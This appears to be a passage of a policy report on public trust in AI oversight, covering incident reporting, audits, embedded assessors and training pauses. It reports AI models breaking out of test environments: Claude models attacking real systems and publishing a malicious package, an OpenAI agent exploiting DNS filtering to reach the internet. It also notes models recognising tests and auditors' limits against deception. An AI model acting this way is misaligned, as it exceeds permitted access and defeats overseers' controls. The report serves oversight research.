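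The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a scheme in 1975 to collect reports of near misses, and promised leniency to people who used it. But the FAA also suspends pilots' licences, so it was asking pilots to report their own mistakes to the agency that could ground them. It soon accepted that they would report more freely to somebody else, and asked NASA, which understood aviation and had no power over pilots, to collect the reports instead. NASA opened its Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976, and the FAA still funds it.

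Suppose a pilot accidentally climbs 500 feet above her assigned altitude. She has ten days to send NASA an account of what happened. An analyst reads it and may phone her with questions, then detaches the strip that identifies her and returns it to her with a date stamp. NASA keeps no record of her name. Staff can add the account to a database that anyone can search once they have removed other identifying details.

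The FAA may still learn about the mistake from radar data and find that she broke a rule. But if she can produce the stamped strip, it will not fine her or suspend her licence, as long as the mistake was inadvertent, did not involve a crime or an accident, and did not show that she was unfit to fly. She also must not have been found in violation during the previous five years. The FAA cannot use the report itself as evidence against her unless it describes a crime or an accident, and NASA passes those reports on to the authorities.

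NASA received a few thousand reports a year at first and around 100,000 a year shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. Over the same decades, fatal accidents on American airlines became much rarer. It is hard to say how much of the growth in reports came from trust, because reporting also became easier and the incentives to report are strong. But the FAA had already offered leniency before NASA took over, and evidently did not think that was enough while the FAA itself received the reports.

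Similar schemes have broken down when the people reporting stopped trusting one of the parties. At American Airlines, pilots could also report mistakes to a committee from the airline, their union and the FAA. That programme began in 1994 and lapsed in 2008, when the airline and the union could not agree on how far to protect pilots from company discipline. The FAA's leniency did little to help pilots who thought the airline would punish them.

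Like the NASA system, California's SB 53 keeps reports confidential, but it doesn't offer the same leniency. Nothing in it stops the attorney general from using a developer's report against that developer. An engineer who admits to leaving a test connected to the internet by mistake would probably get no credit for admitting it. A scheme closer to aviation's would send such admissions to a technical body that can't fine anyone, and would protect the engineer from her employer and the state.

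Pilots report partly to protect their licences, but chatbot users face no penalty, so protection from penalties would do less to encourage them to report. They need an easy form and some reason to think reporting matters.

### Emergency calls after police violence

People who call the police are closer to the position of an ordinary user deciding whether to report an AI incident. In October 2004, off-duty police officers in Milwaukee beat Frank Jude, an unarmed man, and a local newspaper revealed the details the following February. Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2016), in *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community*, compared emergency calls before and after the story. They estimated that residents made about 22,200 fewer calls than they otherwise would have, and that the effect lasted more than a year. Black neighbourhoods accounted for more than half of the drop.

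*Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?* (Zoorob 2020) found that this result depended on one anomalous week at the end of December 2005, 47 weeks after the story. Once Zoorob accounted for that week, the drop could have been due to chance. Desmond and colleagues defended their conclusion in a published reply. But if the story made people stop calling, the drop should not depend on a single week almost a year later, so the Milwaukee data are weak evidence either way.

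People may also call less because there is less to report. *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-Profile Acts of Police Violence*, by Ang, Bencsik and colleagues, accounts for this by comparing emergency calls with gunshots detected by sensors in several American cities. After a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, calls fell relative to the number of gunshots detected. This is better evidence that people became less willing to report than a fall in calls alone. However, the pandemic and the protests were changing city life at the same time, and people who hear shots every night may stop calling regardless of what they think of the police.

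In these cities, people had to report to the organisation whose conduct had discouraged them from doing so. A user who can report a dangerous answer only to the chatbot's developer is in a similar position. The evidence gives some reason to expect fewer reports after a scandal, but doesn't show how many fewer.

### Anthropic's disclosures and the federal inquiry

In July 2026, OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and on 30 July disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. In the tests, which an outside partner had built, the models were told they had no internet access, although they did. In the most serious case, a model published a malicious software package, and 15 systems installed it.

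The search had missed some records, which Anthropic found in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. Britain's AI Security Institute had reported a separate incident from its own tests on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

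Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. By September it concluded that the models were reasoning in a biased way that justified continuing, and were reckless about the harm they might do. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

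Anthropic attributes both the incomplete search and the early explanation partly to its wish to disclose quickly. Short deadlines like New York's will probably produce more of these corrections, and the law lets developers amend their reports. People may take a correction as a sign of honesty or as proof that the original account was spin, depending on whether they trust the company.

Apparently none of the four incidents had to be reported under SB 53. Anthropic mentions no deaths or injuries and says the models never tried to hide what they did. The public might never have heard about the incidents if Anthropic had not chosen to look for them and publish what it found.

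The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI the same summer. Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that news of the inquiry came amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed incidents. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency had subpoenaed both companies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* adds that a spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and that the FTC wants documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

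The FTC has not explained what prompted its inquiry into Anthropic, so it is not clear that the company's candour was the reason. A subpoena is also not a penalty, and the agency sent one to OpenAI too, whose breach the victim had already made public. But other developers can see that Anthropic volunteered information about its failures and was under federal investigation within months. Some may decide to search their own records less thoroughly.

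### Whether candour pays

A developer that finds an incident nobody else knows about can disclose it, at a cost D, or keep quiet and risk a larger cost H if the incident becomes public. If the chance of exposure is p, and the developer cares only about its own costs, it will disclose when D is less than p × H. If D is $10 million and H is $50 million, it will disclose if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 20%.

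Distrust can change this calculation in either direction. If suspicious customers treat any confession as confirmation of what they already thought, D rises. If they are especially unforgiving of a cover-up, H rises. If distrust added $10 million to both in this example, the developer would keep quiet unless it thought exposure was at least 33% likely. Regulators can encourage disclosure by reducing D through leniency or increasing p through inspections and whistleblower protection.

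*Stealing thunder* (Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen, 2005) found that people rated an organisation as more credible when it revealed a crisis itself than when they first heard about it from someone else. That comparison leaves out the outcome a developer may be hoping for, in which nobody finds out. It also measures opinions after one story rather than opinions of a company people have distrusted for years.

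Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters after the University of Michigan Health System began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation. Claims may also have been falling elsewhere in Michigan, so disclosure may not explain the whole drop, but it evidently didn't cause the surge in lawsuits that a cautious lawyer might have predicted. Patients received money as well as an admission, which chatbot users generally do not.

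In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities regulated under American environmental law were more likely to disclose their own violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, and if disclosure brought immunity. This suggests that the FTC's inquiry could encourage AI developers to disclose more by making them expect to be caught, provided that the agency treats those that come forward more leniently than those that don't.

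However, leniency can damage trust in the regulator. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for fuselage cracks on dozens of planes. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure and let the airline keep flying the planes before inspecting them. Two FAA inspectors told Congress. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine in March 2008, and a House committee held a hearing the following month. Southwest's disclosure had worked as intended until outsiders learned how the FAA had responded. An AI regulator could reduce this risk by publishing what it requires in return for leniency, such as a deadline for fixing the problem.

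### Why few reports do not mean few incidents

The number of reports depends on how many incidents happen, how many of them people notice, and how many of those they report. Suppose one developer's chatbot causes 1,000 incidents in a year, another's causes 200, and users notice half of the incidents with each. If the first developer's users distrust it and report only 2% of what they notice, it receives 10 reports. If the second developer's users report 20%, it receives 20. Anyone judging by the number of reports would think the second chatbot was twice as dangerous, although it caused a fifth as many incidents.

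A rise in reports may reflect more trust rather than more harm, as happened with reported Ebola cases in Sierra Leone. NASA warns users of its aviation data that voluntary reports can't show how often a problem occurs. A regulator that criticised developers for a rise in reports would give them a reason to hide the reporting form.

The number of incidents a developer reports also depends on how thoroughly it searches. Anthropic's count rose from three to four because it searched more records, not because its models had behaved worse. A developer that has disclosed no incidents may have safer models, or may never have searched its records.

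A regulator can estimate how many incidents go unreported if it has a second source of information, as the gunshot sensors were for emergency calls. Suppose users report 40 incidents, and inspectors find 30 in a random sample of the developer's logs, including six that users also reported. Users therefore reported one in five of the incidents that inspectors found. If that rate holds for all incidents, there were about 200 in total. This estimate will be too low if users and inspectors both tend to notice the most obvious incidents, but it is much closer to the true total than 40.

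This method needs access to the developer's logs, which SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services. Without that access or another independent source, California's first annual total will be hard to interpret. A low number could mean that serious incidents are rare, that the definition excludes most of them, or that the people who saw them saw no point in reporting them to the state.

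## Audits: when an outside check is believed

An audit requires nothing of users except that they believe its findings. Large majorities of Americans support independent review, but if people distrust the auditor as well as the developer, a finding that a model is safe will persuade few of them. The developer usually chooses the auditor and negotiates the terms, and sometimes pays for the audit.

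### What an auditor would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way of auditing the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Auditors would use non-public information to check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true and to compare its practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as a system deleting critical files; theft of models or user data; and social harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

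The proposal calls for auditing the whole company. An auditor who looks only at a public chatbot could correctly find it well controlled and miss a riskier model that staff use internally. The finding could also go out of date within days if the developer gives the chatbot a new tool or relaxes a filter. An audit limited to OpenAI's public products would probably have missed the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face breach.

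Auditors would examine computing hardware and management as well as models. Records of computing use can reveal a large training run the developer has not disclosed. Staff interviews can show whether anyone follows the written safety rules when a release is late.

### How sure an auditor can be

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor does | What could still go unnoticed | Rough cost |
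|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Tests one system for a few weeks or months and mostly accepts the company's statements | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| Moderate | Spends months repeating some of the company's own tests and interviewing staff | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| High | Monitors the company for years and can examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools | Several million dollars a year |
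| Very high | Uses several independent teams, unannounced inspections and checks on the hardware itself | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend limited assurance as a minimum and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the leading developers. When they wrote in January 2026, only limited assurance had been tried, for example when the evaluation organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They thought the two highest levels might become feasible in 2027, but only with heavy investment.

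Different levels of audit would satisfy different sceptics. A moderate audit can catch sloppy work and cherry-picked test results, so someone who thinks OpenAI is honest but careless might accept it. Someone who thinks OpenAI would lie has little reason to, because the auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical reader would not rely on even a high-assurance audit when the stakes were very high.

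Americans seem to doubt AI companies' motives more than their ability, so many of them may suspect that a developer would deceive its auditors. Nobody can yet do an audit that would convince these people. A large developer could easily afford one, but it would have to give outsiders far more access than any developer has so far, and some of the technology for detecting deception doesn't exist.

Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They have a stake in more auditing, although the paper states openly how little today's audits can detect.

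Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Whether people believe the audit findings will depend on how deeply the auditors investigate and what they stand to lose by giving a client a failing result.

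### Why a reader may discount a pass

The auditor's reputation matters a great deal, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a reader thinks a new AI system has a 70% chance of being safe, and that a safe system passes its audit 95% of the time. If the auditor is strict, an unsafe system passes only 20% of the time.

If 700 of 1,000 such systems are safe, the strict auditor passes 665 of the safe ones and 60 of the 300 unsafe ones. Of the 725 that pass, 665 are safe, so a pass should raise the reader's confidence that a system is safe from 70% to about 92%. A lenient auditor, who passes unsafe systems 80% of the time, passes 665 safe systems and 240 unsafe ones, so a pass raises confidence only to about 73%.

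An auditor that hopes to be rehired has a reason to give the client the benefit of the doubt, even if it takes no bribes. Some unsafe systems will pass as a result.

Now take a reader who distrusts the developer and starts with only 30% confidence.

| Confidence before the audit | After a pass from the strict auditor | After a pass from the lenient auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 92% | 73% |
| 30% | 67% | 34% |

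The strict auditor shifts the distrustful reader's view by 37 points and the trusting reader's by 22. The lenient auditor barely affects either. On these numbers, people who distrust a developer can still learn a lot from an audit if they believe the auditor would have failed an unsafe system.

People can reasonably ignore a lenient auditor's praise but believe its criticism. Suppose the lenient auditor passes 99% of safe systems. It would fail seven of the 700 safe systems and 60 of the 300 unsafe ones, so a failure should cut the first reader's confidence that a system is safe from 70% to about 10%. Alarming findings about AI companies do seem to get attention. In November 2026, a METR report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).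 But METR has no reputation for leniency, and many of those who called for regulation were presumably worried already.

If outsiders can't tell strict auditors from lenient ones, careful developers get little reward for choosing a strict one. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, compare AI to George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones discount every seller's claims. They cite a survey of 56 venture capital practitioners, of whom 73% thought that companies with more responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. If professional investors struggle to judge AI companies, chatbot users are unlikely to do better.

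Papakonstantinou and colleagues conclude that AI needs independent certification. Certification would help only if buyers could judge the certifiers, so it moves the problem of trust to a new organisation. This may still be an improvement, because a few certifiers are easier to scrutinise than thousands of products.

### Changing who pays the auditor

The best evidence that an auditor's incentives affect its findings comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with a high potential to pollute to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement over two years with 473 plants, randomly assigning about half of them to it.

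Under the new rules, plants no longer picked their auditors, who were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a common pool. Other engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, while independent measurements put the share at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the pollution levels they reported were 50–70% higher.

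Actual pollution at the plants under the new rules then fell by about 0.2 standard deviations relative to the other plants, mainly because the worst polluters cleaned up. More honest audits therefore led plants to pollute less, as well as giving the regulator better information.

The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much random assignment, the source of the fee and the repeat measurements each contributed. But some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the arrangement mattered more than their character.

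An AI regulator would find parts of this hard to copy. Particulate pollution has a legal limit and a standard way to measure it, but researchers don't agree on how to measure whether a model is safe. A second team could still repeat an auditor's tests on the same model to check whether the auditor had reported the results honestly. Random assignment would also do less with only a few qualified auditors and developers, because each auditor would keep meeting the same companies, but an auditor still could not win more work by pleasing them.

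Auditor independence is especially important in AI because the industry is concentrated in a few large developers. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose accounting frauds went undetected, as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They recommend publishing auditors' financial ties, requiring a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, and creating a public body that can revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. For the higher levels of assurance, they think someone other than the developer should pay for the audit.

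The Gujarat study shows how to make an audit trustworthy, but it did not survey people who lived near the factories about whether they believed the new reports. The public might not notice the difference unless somebody told them who had paid for the audit.

### Whether certificates make people trust AI

Two experiments suggest that a certificate can raise trust in an AI system, but that much depends on who issues it. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people about scenarios where an AI system did or did not carry a label showing it had passed an audit. The label made people more trusting and more willing to use the system, especially when more was at stake. In the accompanying interviews, people thought a label could address worries about privacy more easily than worries about performance.

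*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found less benefit. Seals of approval generally made no difference to trust in an AI system. They raised it only among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal, as the calculation above would predict. Participants most wanted verification, but they also had the most trouble understanding seals based on it.

Broader research on public attitudes to AI suggests the same. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, reports that trust in institutions can stand in for confidence in the AI systems themselves. For example, a patient may accept an AI diagnosis because she trusts the health service that uses it.

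Neither experiment closely resembles an audit of OpenAI, because the participants judged systems they had just read about, while many people already have firm opinions of the big developers. A better test would give everyone the same favourable audit of a developer they know and vary only who carried it out and who paid for it. If the payer made no difference, the only argument for a common pool would be that it makes audits more accurate.

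### Comfort instead of knowledge

The accounting scholar Michael Power doubts that more auditing necessarily tells outsiders more. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he argues that auditors often check an organisation's systems for controlling its work rather than the work itself. Organisations respond by producing whatever is easy to audit. Audits can therefore reassure people without telling them much about what is going on. When an audit misses a disaster, the usual response is to demand more audits.

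An AI developer could write a safety checklist and have managers sign it before each release. An auditor could then confirm that every release has a signed checklist without anyone finding out whether the tests on the list would catch a model that deceives its users.

The Gujarat experiment partly answers Power's objection, because its auditors measured pollution directly and pollution fell. His objection is strongest against audits that only check paperwork, a real danger at the limited level, where the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. It also has some force against direct testing because, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues note, advanced models can increasingly recognise a test and change their behaviour. An honest auditor could therefore run every test properly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

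Readers may also find an audit more reassuring than the auditor intended. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in accounting, where the public thinks a clean audit rules out fraud and auditors think they have promised much less. After a limited audit of an AI system, the auditor might conclude only that three weeks of testing found no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A journalist could shorten that to "safe" in a headline. If the system then helped someone attack a hospital, people might stop believing stricter auditors as well.

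### What outsiders can check for themselves

Outsiders can sometimes judge a developer without an auditor by comparing its promises with what it publishes. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including on safety testing, model security and research on risks to society. For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

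The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so a company could score zero without breaking a promise. The companies had committed to public reporting in only one of the eight areas, and a company may keep quiet about its security to avoid helping thieves. Some of the 16 companies also do little model development, so the commitment on weights hardly applied to them. The scores therefore measure how much outsiders could verify rather than how safely a company behaves, and the top scorer was later responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

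The low score for security shows what an audit can add. A developer can't publish the details of its defences without weakening them, but an auditor could inspect them in private and publish only the conclusion. Readers would then have some evidence where they now have almost none. But they couldn't check the auditor's work, so trust in the auditor matters most here.

### OpenAI, METR and three dismissed researchers

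OpenAI's dealings with METR show how much an auditor depends on people inside the company. OpenAI brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation.

The two sides disagree about why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It gave few details. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting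 safety ahead of its short-term interests.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a fuller account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They say that OpenAI was still working out its policies during the investigation, that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood, and that none of the three leaked a story about new AI designs to the press. METR plays no part in their account of the other two cases. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had accidentally opened an executive's email through access she had asked the IT department to remove, and reported it within minutes.

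Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company may have good reasons to control what its staff give an auditor, since the material could include trade secrets or security weaknesses. But the dismissals could make audits less reliable even if OpenAI was justified. If an engineer decides not to mention a concern to METR, neither METR nor the readers of its report will know what was missed.

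OpenAI kept working with METR after the dismissals, although the three researchers had feared it would use them as a reason to stop. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four organisations that would place assessors inside the company.

### How much OpenAI's assessors can see

Sam Altman promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic announced a similar plan. OpenAI's November pilot is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form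 of training by trial and error, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access.

The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks more like contract work than an independent assessment. He welcomes the voluntary pilot as a whole but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise.

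Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to interview staff. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to give them deeper access over time.

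The rules on publication matter as much as access. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that in September OpenAI had also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could use, but it gives the company some control over when bad news appears.

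Giving Apollo the right to describe what it could not see may make its findings more believable than a few extra interviews would. Readers can't judge how likely an assessor was to miss an unsafe system unless they know where it was unable to look. People who already suspect OpenAI will probably assume it is hiding something in each gap, but they would have suspected something anyway. Other readers will learn how much weight to give the findings.

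A developer's own account is a poor substitute for an outside audit. Representative Greg Casar (2026) asked OpenAI about its security incidents in August and received an answer at the end of the month. He called it insufficient, partly because the company had not released the logs he wanted. In Casar's reading, OpenAI admitted to significant security errors, but without the logs he couldn't check whether it had left anything out.

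### Who should do the auditing

Government bodies, private firms and non-profit organisations each have a different weakness.

| Auditor | Independence | Expertise | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government body | Doesn't need developers' fees, but answers to politicians | Often struggles to recruit and keep specialists | Low in the United States, and it shifts with the party in power |
| Private firm | Weak if the developer chooses and pays it | Can pay for specialists and bring in other firms | Probably depends on who pays |
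| Non-profit | Needs developers' permission for access, and sometimes their money | Strong in organisations such as METR, which are small | Closest to the "independent experts" whom Americans trust most on AI |

British and American government institutes have tested models before release and found faults that the developers then fixed. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could keep up with the technology, and they worry about giving one institution too much power over AI. They prefer private auditors, including non-profits, under government supervision. They think governments would probably have to take part in audits at the highest level of assurance, because some of the information would be secret and the results would need official standing.

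Their preference fits the polls fairly well. But a non-profit that can work only where OpenAI lets it is less independent than the phrase "independent experts" suggests, and it might lose public trust if more people knew about this limit.

A legal right of access would make auditors much less dependent on the developers they examine. A state such as Illinois could accredit a group of auditors, assign one to each developer, pay them from a fee charged to all developers, and send a second team to repeat some of the tests. Developers would have no say in who audited them. The auditors could still be wrong, but a sceptic would have much less reason to think the developer had bought the result.

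## Emergency shutdowns: who would accept one, and on whose word

A developer can stop training a model without asking anyone outside the company, and few people would notice. If it shuts down a chatbot that millions of people use at work, they immediately lose the tool and have to take someone's word that the shutdown was necessary. Distrust therefore does little to prevent a developer from halting training, but it could make it hard to keep a widely used chatbot offline. How hard would depend largely on who ordered the shutdown and what they gained from it.

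### Four things a shutdown can stop

| What stops | Who loses something at once | What the public has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Training of a new model | The developer and its investors | Nothing |
| Release of a finished model | The developer and customers waiting for the model | Put up with a delay |
| One model already in use | People who prefer that model | Switch to another |
| A whole service | Everyone who relies on it, including people who don't know they do | Manage without it, possibly for weeks |

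The 80% support in Verasight's poll was for blocking a release. Shutting down a whole service would affect many more people, including some who never use it. A hospital pharmacist, for example, may use a chatbot to check for drug interactions without her patients knowing. If the service stopped overnight, she would have to check another way, and some patients would wait longer for their medicine.

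As with identity checks, people can work around a shutdown by using a rival service or a model on their own computer. An order against one chatbot could push some of its users, especially those who think the order was unnecessary, towards models that nobody monitors.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused training twice within three months in 2026. The first pause followed the Hugging Face breach and lasted two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the procedure the company then adopted. Automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they have to pause the training run or test immediately.

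The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, an AI agent was looking up information inside a closed test environment. After failing to reach a search engine, it found a weakness in how the environment filtered DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used it to contact a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company paused training and evaluation of its latest models and abandoned the training run involved.

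OpenAI has since described a faster way to stop a model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a system called Control Room can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. If Control Room fails, the output of the most capable research models also stops.

OpenAI didn't need users' consent for the September pause. ChatGPT and OpenAI's API kept running, so even people who deeply distrusted the company had no way or reason to obstruct the pause.

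### Whether outsiders could tell that training had stopped

Published accounts disagree on when the second pause began. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* puts the decision on Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing other incidents involving government websites. In November, OpenAI said the pause had run from 20 September to 1 October. Both accounts may be roughly right if the company stopped work on the 20th and announced it on the 25th. In that case, the public didn't know about the pause for its first five days and has only OpenAI's word that work had stopped by then.

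Someone watching a data centre from outside would struggle to tell whether a large training run had stopped, because the same chips can train a new model or answer ChatGPT users' questions. An auditor with access to records of computing use could check this.

Inventing a pause would still be risky for OpenAI, because many employees would know that training had continued and one of them might tell a journalist. The pause therefore probably happened much as OpenAI described it. It is harder to judge whether it lasted long enough, because OpenAI said it would resume only when it was itself confident that it had additional safeguards.

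Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face breach, thinks much of the talk about verification is premature. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and see which investigators are too friendly to the companies.

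OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. A run would then stop by default unless the developer could justify continuing it. But somebody has to read the documentation, and the first attempt to involve outsiders has already led to a dispute. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had narrowed the assessment to one part of one model's training. OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo could not confirm that OpenAI had stopped training everywhere else.

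A court may be able to see more than a voluntary assessor, because a judge can compel a company to hand over records that an assessor can only request. EconoTimes reports that in November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents allegedly escaped test environments, and asked for an order requiring safeguards.

A pause at one company takes effect even if nobody believes it has happened, but whether people believe it matters when someone else's decision depends on the pause, for example if Google agrees to slow down on condition that OpenAI does too.

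### Slowing down together

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Less than a week later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies on behalf of subscribers nationwide.

Subscribers suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google argue that rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly than competition would force them to are giving customers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They object to competitors agreeing among themselves to slow down, but accept that any one company may do so for safety's sake. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for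 regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The companies' supporters can reply that competition discourages any company from slowing down alone. In July, senior employees at several developers signed a statement describing intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The subscribers cite that statement as evidence that the coordination began months before September, but the pressure it describes is also a reason for someone sincerely worried about safety to want rivals to coordinate. In his essay, Amodei acknowledged the antitrust problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least make them possible. The court will presumably have to decide whether executives who publicly endorse an idea have thereby made an agreement.

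Nick Rowley, the subscribers' lead lawyer, is as frightened of AI as anyone who signed the July statement. He said it could "kill us all" if private, self-serving agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. He and Amodei agree about the danger, but Rowley doesn't believe the companies would use an agreement to reduce it.

In November, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

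Regulatory capture is when an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. For example, a large company may support safety tests that cost millions of dollars because it can afford them and a small rival can't. Anthropic is rich enough to follow rules that might ruin a start-up, so it is reasonable to suspect it of this. But the waiting period would be an odd way to shut out competitors, because the leading developers would probably lose the most from it. They would have to hold back their strongest models while others caught up.

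OpenAI has tried to answer the same suspicion. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, calls for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He would apply federal safety requirements only to a handful of well-funded laboratories, sparing smaller companies the expense. He also argues that public standards would reduce these laboratories' power, because the laboratories largely set their own rules today. That is true if the government writes the standards itself, but much less so if it copies them from the laboratories.

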